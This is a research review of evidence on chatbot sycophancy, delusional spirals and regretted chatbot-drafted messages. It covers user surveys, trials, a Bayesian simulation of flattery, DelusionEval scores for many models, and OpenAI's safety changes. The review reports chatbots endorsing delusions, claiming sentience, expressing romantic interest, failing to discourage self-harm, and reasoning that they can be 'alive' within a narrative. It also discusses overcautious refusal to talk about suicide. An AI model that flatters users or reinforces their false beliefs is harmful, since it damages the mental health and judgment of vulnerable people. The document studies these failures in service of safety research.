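Relatives can report on people who don't think anything is wrong. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports collected through the website of the Human Line Project, the support group through which Moore's team also obtained transcripts. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and judged that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those. Many reports were brief, so the chatbot may also have validated beliefs in cases where the report doesn't mention it.

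Social isolation was 54 percentage points more common in the reports by relatives and others than in those by users. Loss of insight, meaning that a person doesn't recognise their beliefs as a symptom, was 38 points more common. Someone who has lost insight can hardly report it, which supports asking relatives. But relatives may also be more likely to write in about the worst cases, and the data can't separate these explanations.

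Some of the totals depend on which questions the forms included. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appear in 55% of users' own reports and only 9% of the others, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32% is probably too low for this group. The relatives' form did include a question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, which may help explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme. The reports mention recovery in only eight cases and continuing symptoms in 30. The rest give no outcome, so the survey does not show that only 4% recovered.

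It was hard to judge from these accounts even whether a delusion was present. The raters agreed on this 71% of the time (kappa = 0.52), and their agreement on recovery was lower (kappa = 0.35).

The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the reports before sending them to the researchers at King's College London, who received no contact information and will not publish the free text. These steps protect the people described, but they also prevented the researchers from asking follow-up questions or checking a diagnosis. The head of the support group co-authored the paper, though the King's researchers coded and analysed the reports independently.

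The way the group formed shows how strong the selection is. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told WAER (2026), an American radio station, that he messaged about 25 people who had posted about such experiences on Reddit. About ten replied, and six of the replies involved a death or a hospital stay. That proportion clearly doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, and the same selection affects the 185 reports, though less visibly.

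Moderators later put members in touch with researchers and journalists. CBS News interviewed five members of a support group, which had just over 300 members when combined with its sister group for friends and relatives. The transcripts, interviews, survey and news stories may therefore describe many of the same people. Their shared finding that spirals often involve flattery and beliefs about conscious machines is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from independent studies would be.

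### The missing research on regretted messages

None of these studies measured how often people regret sending a message that a chatbot wrote, whether they felt it didn't sound like them, or how the recipient reacted. The best direct evidence is still the cluster of about 50 cases in the Claude study. A third of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mention a relationship breakdown, but nobody recorded whether a chatbot's message played a part. The Danish student contacted several politicians, and some of Yang's interviewees approached outsiders about their ideas. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether a chatbot drafted those messages or whether the senders later regretted them.

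Psychiatric records are a poor source of data on regretted messages, because most people who regret a message, such as a text to an ex-partner, don't see a psychiatrist about it. A survey of the general public would be much better. It would also be easier to run than a survey about delusions, because the sender's own judgment is enough to establish that a message was regretted.

In such a survey, researchers could ask people about the last personal message they sent that a chatbot had drafted, and about the last difficult one they wrote themselves. The second question would provide a baseline, because people regret their own messages too. If 1% of 2,000 people regretted sending the chatbot's draft, that would be about 20 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. No company has published the share of people who regretted a chatbot-drafted message among those who sent one.

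People who kept a diary for a few weeks would be less likely to forget minor regrets. The researchers would not need to see any messages. Nadia, who regretted her breakup text, could tick a box without naming Owen or revealing his debts.

Owen's side would be harder to study. If researchers contacted him through Nadia, they would reveal that a chatbot had written the text. If they surveyed recipients separately, they would have to rely on people's guesses about which messages a chatbot wrote, and Owen may never have suspected that the text was one of them.

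## Experiments with volunteers and simulated conversations

A survey can't easily show whether spending hours with a chatbot makes people unhappy or whether they turned to it because they were already unhappy. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and about a year later surveyed the 439 who came back. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to less contact with other people. But a divorce could also reduce someone's social contact, lower their well-being and make them want a companion. The 63% who dropped out may also have fared differently from those who stayed. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

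Researchers can deal with the divorce problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. With large groups, about the same share of each will be going through a divorce. If one group then does worse by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. Trying to cause a delusion would be unethical, so researchers have tested milder effects, such as whether flattery makes people more stubborn in a quarrel.

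### Flattery in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half the participants, chosen at random, got a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The others got a version instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

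In the other two experiments, people imagined being the person in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. The table shows how much the flattering replies shifted the average ratings.

| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right by | Less willing to make amends by |
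|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.07 points | 1.34 points |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points | 1.04 points |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.03 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. Even there, a shift of one point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation is considerable.

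However, the live experiment had no neutral chatbot. It compared one that took the user's side with one that criticized the user, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves. A chatbot that only asked questions might have produced a result anywhere between the two. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and users who behaved well were not misled if the chatbot told them so. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because outside readers had agreed on a verdict.

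Neither a warm tone nor the label changed how much the flattery affected people's judgment of the conflict. Telling users that a reply comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The flattering version also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain its effect. Nadia, the nurse who regretted her breakup text, might have changed it if the chatbot had asked how Owen would feel when he read it.

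Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use that chatbot again. This fits the high approval ratings in the Claude study, although the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested in that study did not clearly favor disempowering replies.

The experiments are relevant to regretted messages but did not measure regret. In the imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person but did not send it. Participants rated their intentions within minutes of the conversation, and someone who refused to apologise then may do so the next day.

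In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the team says it chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and the disclosure of sensitive facts. After the live chat, it told participants not to take the chatbot's opinion as a real judgment, because the team had assigned that opinion in advance. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the results provide little evidence about people in a crisis.

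### Asking again two weeks later

To find out what people do after a conversation, researchers have to contact them again. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They had 2,302 people, selected to represent the UK population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants answered follow-up questions.

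Of the people who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The researchers had also randomly assigned each person in the advice group to one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in their safety instructions, how specific their suggestions were and whether they had the user's personal details. Only the personal details made a clear difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

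The control group's figure shows that "following advice" can mean something as minor as trying a new recipe. But when software rated the stakes of the advice as high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed it. People may still be selective about which advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the chatbot justified it badly.

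The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could easily be chance. In every group, a similar share of participants, 6% to 8%, got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. Without a control group, those cases could have looked like harm from the advice. But the control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off asking a friend or not asking anyone.

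The trial also couldn't show the effects of bad advice, because software checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The low number is reassuring about ordinary users asking ordinary questions, but it is weak evidence about someone who returns every night with the same suspicion.

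The follow-up is the most useful part of the design for studying regretted messages. Suppose Nadia had taken part, sent the chatbot's text to Owen and never reopened the conversation. Her transcript would have contained no sign of regret, but two weeks later a researcher could have asked whether she had sent the text and whether she wished she hadn't. Researchers in the trial asked participants whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, which is close to a question about regret.

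Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that writes the whole message or one that helps them write their own. If 10% of people regretted one kind of message and 15% regretted the other, about 700 senders in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting differences in rarer harms would require far larger trials, with about 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000.

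At follow-up, participants may forget what they did, or say they followed the advice because they think the researchers want to hear it. They could also underreport regret if they are embarrassed that they let a chatbot write to their partner.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

Delusional spirals usually take longer than 20 minutes to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive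 use with bad consequences.

The differences between the groups were small. Compared with people who typed, those who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and 0.03 lower on loneliness (from 1 to 4). People assigned personal topics scored 0.03 higher on loneliness than those free to choose their topics, but 0.06 lower on dependence.

These comparisons adjust for how long each person talked, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. The engaging voice led people to talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who talked for five minutes a day was therefore a light user in the voice group but a heavy user in the text group. Comparing the two means comparing different types of user, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

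People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so lonely people may have had more time or more reason to talk, as in the survey of Character.AI users. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all groups over the four weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

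We can learn little about delusional spirals from the trial. Emotional dependence can amplify a spiral, but a person can depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. The participants also used the chatbot much less than people in a spiral do. They exchanged roughly 300 messages each, while the 19 people who donated transcripts to Moore's team averaged more than 20,000.

### Can a perfectly logical user be misled?

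*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied an imaginary user instead of volunteers. This user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs exactly according to the rules of probability. If even an ideal Bayesian can spiral into delusion, careless thinking can't be the whole explanation.

A simple case shows the problem. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is spying on her. She raises the subject five times, and each time the chatbot confirms her suspicion. She assumes that each confirmation is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. She should then multiply the odds by three each time:

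new odds = (1/9) × 3^5 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of about 96%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she treated the chatbot's agreement as impartial evidence when it might have agreed with her whatever the truth was.

Now suppose she knows that the chatbot flatters her in a fraction π of its replies and answers impartially in the rest. An impartial reply would confirm her suspicion 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which is where the factor of three comes from. A flattering reply always confirms it. Each confirmation should then multiply her odds by

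(π + 0.6(1 − π)) / (π + 0.2(1 − π))

If half the replies are flattery, this factor is only 1.33, and five confirmations raise her belief from 10% to 32%. If all the replies are flattery, the factor is 1 and her belief stays at 10%.

Knowing the exact rate of flattery therefore protects her well, but real users don't know it. So Chandra and colleagues modeled a user who has to work it out during the conversation. She starts out 50% sure of a false claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more often she states it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds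 at each level of flattery, and counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

They began with a user who believes the chatbot is always impartial. If it is, she seldom becomes confident of something false. Each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so this would take 12 more misleading pieces than accurate ones, which happens in under 1% of conversations. The rate rises as the chatbot flatters her more often, and reaches 50% when it always does. Its replies then contain no information about the world, and she tends to become convinced of whichever view she happens to favour early on.

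Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but does not solve the problem. When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters but never lies does so 64% of the time, because it can choose between two true pieces of evidence and only one has to support the false view. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, she states it so often that the replies, on average, make her more sure. A chatbot can therefore mislead her using only accurate news reports about rare side effects.

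The researchers then told the user how the chatbot might flatter her, but not how often. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation. Spirals become much rarer, but at flattery rates from 10% to 50% they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals decline because the constant agreement lets her recognize the flattery. At lower rates, some of the chatbot's replies are informative, so she is right to give them some weight. An unlucky run of agreement can then convince her both that the chatbot is fairly honest and that the false claim is true.

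Surprisingly, when a user knows about flattery, limiting the chatbot to selecting true evidence makes it more misleading than letting it invent evidence. The researchers suggest that selected facts look more like ordinary evidence, which makes the flattery harder to detect.

The title makes this risk sound greater than it is for an informed user. When someone who reasons perfectly and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong at most 1% of the time. If she starts at 50%, she should therefore fall into a catastrophic spiral in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. The high rates in the simulations occur when the user calculates perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk matters when a chatbot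 has a billion users.

The model also leaves out much of what could make a real spiral better or worse, such as poor sleep, falling in love with the chatbot, or talking to a friend, who would be a source of evidence that the chatbot does not control. The simulation shows that flattery is enough to cause false certainty under its rules, but not how often this happens to people. Two real cases fit the result that being aware of possible flattery does not fully protect a user. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

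### Replaying real spirals to other chatbots

Researchers can also test how a chatbot responds partway through a real spiral without involving the user again. Moore and colleagues did this for DelusionEval, using transcripts that people harmed by chatbots had donated. They selected excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. This gave them 677 conversation histories from 18 people, with 589 distinct excerpts because some were used for more than one behaviour.

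The test replays each excerpt one user message at a time. The new model replies to the first message, and another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for the behaviour in question. The software then discards that reply and gives the new model the first message, the original chatbot's answer and the user's second message. The process repeats until the excerpt ends, so the new model always continues a conversation that another chatbot helped to create.

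The team tested 16 models that were available by May 2026. The table shows how often some of them displayed four of the behaviours. The team measured each behaviour on the excerpts chosen for it.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Gave the user's ideas grand significance | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
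| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 18.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 5.7% |

All the models did better than the original replies on these first three behaviours, but the comparison exaggerates their progress. The team chose the excerpts because the original replies clearly showed the behaviour, so almost any new replies would show it less. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, endorsed delusions less than half as often when tested again. The second row is therefore a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 still did far better than this baseline, while Grok 4.20 did worse on three of the four measures.

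The retest may also have made GPT-4o look safer than it was in use, because it left out any saved instructions or memories of earlier chats. Moore and colleagues accept that they may be underestimating how often such behaviour happens in practice.

Some newer or larger models did worse than older or smaller ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though this behaviour fell sharply with GPT-5.4. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest in 10.7% of its replies on the relevant excerpts, compared with 31.1% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

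A model with a low score can also respond poorly to someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies.

Individual replies show how a spiral can continue despite a user's doubts. One user realised that a memory involving a car had never happened and wondered whether it had come from outside reality. Grok agreed that the event had not taken place, but worked this into the story by explaining the memory as a vision implanted to make the user feel loved. In another excerpt, a user had been talking to a large Qwen model about travelling the world to tell people about it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it could be "alive" within the narrative.

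Some of the behaviours are harmless in the right context. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them warmly, and the judging model gave the reply the top score for positive affirmation, which the test classes as sycophancy. The judging model is also only moderately reliable, matching human labels on the 16 behaviours 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Small differences between models therefore mean little, especially on violence, where the excerpts come from only four people.

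Conversation length mattered more than the short excerpts suggest. In a separate experiment, the team gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0%. Only long conversations can supply the longer histories, so the figures may partly reflect different users. But the team also found that delusional behaviour increased by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages, after accounting for how often the chatbot had already shown it. A company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations could easily miss this increase.

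These results describe what models write, and no user reads the replies. A person might have calmed down after a careful answer from GPT-5.4, or left for a chatbot that agreed with them, but in the test the next user message is the same whatever the model replies. A model might also have kept the conversation from getting that far if it had been used from the start. DelusionEval is good evidence about which chatbots keep a spiral going once they are in one, but it can't show how many people would be harmed.

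### What the test costs the donors

Tests built from donated transcripts create a privacy problem that grows with each new model tested. To test a model on a company's servers, researchers have to send it the conversations, so the donors' words have gone to several AI companies besides the one whose chatbot they used. The 350 extra messages that revealed GPT-5.4's weakness probably included personal details, because the team had checked only the short excerpts by hand.

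The privacy safeguards also affect the results and how easily others can check them. The invented names that replaced real ones were full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat. A model might recognise such a conversation as a test and respond more cautiously. The team will not release the longer histories, so outside researchers will find the more worrying result, which comes from those histories, harder to check than the results from short excerpts.

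Stanford's data agreement does not bind the paper's readers, who can see excerpts from users' messages, including declarations of love, one family's holiday plans and a threat against a named public figure. With the names changed, a stranger could do little with most of these excerpts, but a relative who had seen the original chat might recognise them.

Researchers could avoid collecting private conversations by inventing the users, as several earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions did. Moore and colleagues object that real delusional spirals are hard to imitate because they are long, strange and tied to one person's life. Their own results support this, since an invented exchange of 20 messages would have missed the problem they found in long conversations. They hope that organisations with more transcripts will use their method. A chatbot company could run it on its own servers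 and publish only the scores, without sharing any conversations. But outsiders would have to trust those scores, and unless the company asked for consent, its users would have less say over the use of their conversations than the 18 donors did.

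## What the findings have changed for users

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT answers people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or heavy attachment to it. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also let adults name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis. The company reports large improvements, though mostly on tests it designed itself. None of these changes deals with regretted messages.

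Individual tragedies seem to have prompted the changes more than research did. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish its plans early. It also described a weakness relevant to delusions. If a user who hadn't slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with them. OpenAI promised an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest.

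### The October 2025 update

The update came two months later. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges their fear, tells them that no aircraft can steal thoughts, and suggests a calming exercise and talking to a friend or a professional. ChatGPT can firmly reject the claim because it is physically impossible. A user who suspects a colleague of spying is harder to answer because the suspicion could be true.

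OpenAI measured the effect of the update in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall on difficult conversations, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that met OpenAI's standard in its automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
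| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65% to 80% improvement is based on live use. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 10% of all replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It also counts any reply that departs from its written guides in any way as undesired, so many of these replies may have been harmless.

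The largest gain was on the automated test, where failures for psychosis and mania fell from 73% of replies to 8%. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade its answers, so the score partly reflects how well the model learned the guides.

The clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies, found smaller improvements. In August, OpenAI had estimated that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would mean that the October version gave about 74% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found only 39% fewer. The gap may be due to the unusually difficult conversations they were judging. The software that scored live conversations may also have classified fewer replies as poor than the clinicians would have.

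Independent researchers have since found that GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in DelusionEval, a test that replays donated transcripts to newer chatbots. This supports OpenAI's general claim of improvement but can't confirm the size of the October change. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8% of the chats in their donated logs, still showed sycophancy and delusional content. They had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o, and some of the GPT-5 chats may predate the October update.

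These tests all assess what the chatbot writes, so they don't show whether users became less deluded or whether anyone saw a doctor because ChatGPT suggested it.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but give a harmful response many messages later. The company explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

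One likely reason is that, in the donated transcripts Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it. Even short conversations can affect a model's answers. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' answers to a moral dilemma changed after ten rounds of discussion.

Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of receiving at least one harmful reply is 1% after ten replies and 63% after 1,000.

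OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The chart it published covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would go along with a conspiracy theory for 500 messages. In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Many delusional spirals span separate chats. OpenAI has been working on ways for ChatGPT to respond appropriately in a new chat if the user expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one. This requires carrying a very sensitive fact from one conversation to the next, where someone who shares the account might see it.

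### Asking users later

Claude users tended to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, so a company that trains its chatbot on immediate approval may reward replies that people later regret. In a December 2025 letter, 42 US attorneys general similarly warned 13 AI companies that relying too heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead a chatbot to fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

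A company could collect delayed feedback by asking users again after they have seen the consequences. Suppose 1,000 people get a complete breakup text from a chatbot, and another 1,000 get help writing their own. The same day, 800 of the first group and 700 of the second press thumbs-up. Two weeks later, 150 of the first group and 100 of the second regret what they sent. Training on the later answers instead of the immediate ratings would favour helping people write their own text over writing it for them.

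Few users would answer. If one in ten did, the company would have about 15 regrets to compare with 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Luettgau and colleagues got answers from about 95% of their participants after two to three weeks, but those people had signed up for a trial. The researchers also didn't use the answers to train a chatbot, so they tested only the first half of the idea.

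Delayed feedback would do little about delusions, because most of the Claude users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still held them and would probably give the chatbot another thumbs-up. The follow-up question also creates a privacy risk. The company has to keep a record that Nadia, the nurse from the earlier example, asked for a breakup text, and somebody else could see a notification about it.

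A chatbot could also prompt users to reflect before they send a message it drafted. It usually can't tell when someone copies a draft into another app, so it would have to prompt them when it provides the draft, for instance by asking how the recipient is likely to feel. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery suggest that such a question might help, but they didn't test one. People would soon ignore the question if it appeared with every routine message, such as a birthday greeting. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during very long sessions, but those reminders don't ask users to reconsider a message before sending it.

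### Reaching one person in trouble

An aggregate analysis might show that hundreds of people regret a breakup text every week, but nobody could use it to reach one of them before they send it. To help a particular person, a company has to analyse conversations as they happen and know whose they are. OpenAI does this for users who may harm themselves or others.

| Response | Who learns what | Cost of a false alarm |
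|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Only the company's software detects the risk; the user sees a helpline number | An irrelevant message |
| Human review of threats to others | Trained staff read the conversation, and the police may learn of an imminent threat | A banned account or a police visit |
| Trusted-contact alert | Trained staff review the case, and the contact learns that self-harm came up | A frightened friend, and a sensitive disclosure |
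| Parental notification | A parent learns of possible acute distress | Conflict at home, or danger if the parent is the cause |

Referring users to a crisis line is the least intrusive response, but it depends on the user to call. Many of the people in Moore and colleagues' study went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and the researchers doubt that phone numbers work for everyone. They suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. A bill analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would stop a chatbot from replying after a credible sign of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. That could prevent a dangerous answer, but it could also leave a suicidal person waiting for a reply.

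Reviewers would see many false alarms. The software that labelled the donated transcripts flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them confirmed only 82. Among ordinary users, who express violent intent far less often, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Even a correct alarm could harm a user with a persecutory delusion. Someone who thinks they are being watched would learn that strangers had read their conversation, and a visit from the police could confirm their fears. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

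Users have more control over the alerts described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send the contact a short notice. The notice gives self-harm as the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but it includes no part of the chat.

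Leaving the transcript out of the notice protects much of the user's privacy, but the notice still reveals something many people would tell nobody. If Nadia had chosen her partner, Owen, to receive notices and forgotten to remove him after they broke up, he would still get one. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not reflect exactly what a user is going through.

Meeting the one-hour target also requires a lot of staff. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or almost 9,000 an hour. If 1% of them had named a contact, reviewers would face about 90 cases an hour before counting false alarms.

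The feature misses many of the people it might help. Someone with no friends or relatives has nobody to name to receive alerts. A user with severe delusions about a plot would not trigger an alert without mentioning self-harm. OpenAI bases the design on expert guidance that social connection reduces the risk of suicide, but its announcement includes no evidence that the alerts reduce it.

Teenagers have less choice. OpenAI's parental controls, available since September 2025, include alerts about acute distress on linked teen accounts. A law California passed in September 2026 will require companies to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes the trigger as "signs of emotional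 distress", which would produce far more alerts. Some parents will learn of a danger in time to act, but a teenager who tells a chatbot about violence at home may be less safe if the violent parent receives the alert.

Any of these alerts could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, since privacy is one of the reasons they do it. This would be hard to detect, because the number of alerts would fall whether fewer people reached a crisis or people in crisis stopped mentioning it. A company could tell which had happened by introducing alerts for a random group of volunteers first, then surveying everyone about their wellbeing and whether they had held anything back.

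### The cost of too much caution

Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. They also cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial suggests that for people who would otherwise wait months for treatment, a chatbot that refuses to discuss their problems could be worse than one that tries to help. It doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, or that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT would do as well.

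Refusing to talk about suicide can be a mistake. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, although dwelling on fantasies about suicide may make things worse. A chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with a phone number avoids that risk but also denies users the benefit of talking.

The researchers do recommend one firm restriction, that general chatbots should never claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This would spoil some harmless fiction, but one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A rule against drafting personal messages would be much harder to justify. It would prevent some regretted texts, but it would also deny help to somebody writing in a second language or looking for calm words to leave an abusive partner.

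Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants for independent tests of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing, and it wants those tests to penalise excessive caution as well as harmful replies. For example, a chatbot should give ordinary diet advice but recognise when the same advice would endanger a user with a history of disordered eating. Anthropic also wants the tests to cover long conversations and to check automated scoring against experts' judgment. Grantees will publish their tests for any developer to use. The grants fund tests of chatbots, so the results won't directly show what happens to users.

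### Attorneys general and the courts

The attorneys general made 16 demands in their December 2025 letter. They asked companies to display permanent warnings, log incidents publicly and allow outside audits. They also asked each company to publish a policy on when it will report conversations about self-harm, violence or drugs to professionals, the police or parents. Some of the wording on incident logs matches an earlier list of proposals from Georgetown Law (2025).

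Another demand was that companies promptly notify users who had been exposed to harmful "sycophantic or delusional outputs". Such a notice might reach someone in a delusional spiral who would never ask for help. But a company can send it only if it monitors identifiable users, and the letter doesn't explain how to reconcile this with privacy. The letter also defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, regardless of the user's state of mind, so even a wrong train time could count.

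The letter relied on existing consumer law and could not force anyone to comply. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforces delusions. Five of them had signed the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). OpenAI says it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

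Private lawsuits are further along. In early 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of them, known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The plaintiffs blame a "sycophantic design" for reinforcing delusions and encouraging suicide, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because OpenAI calls it a service and product liability law generally doesn't cover services.

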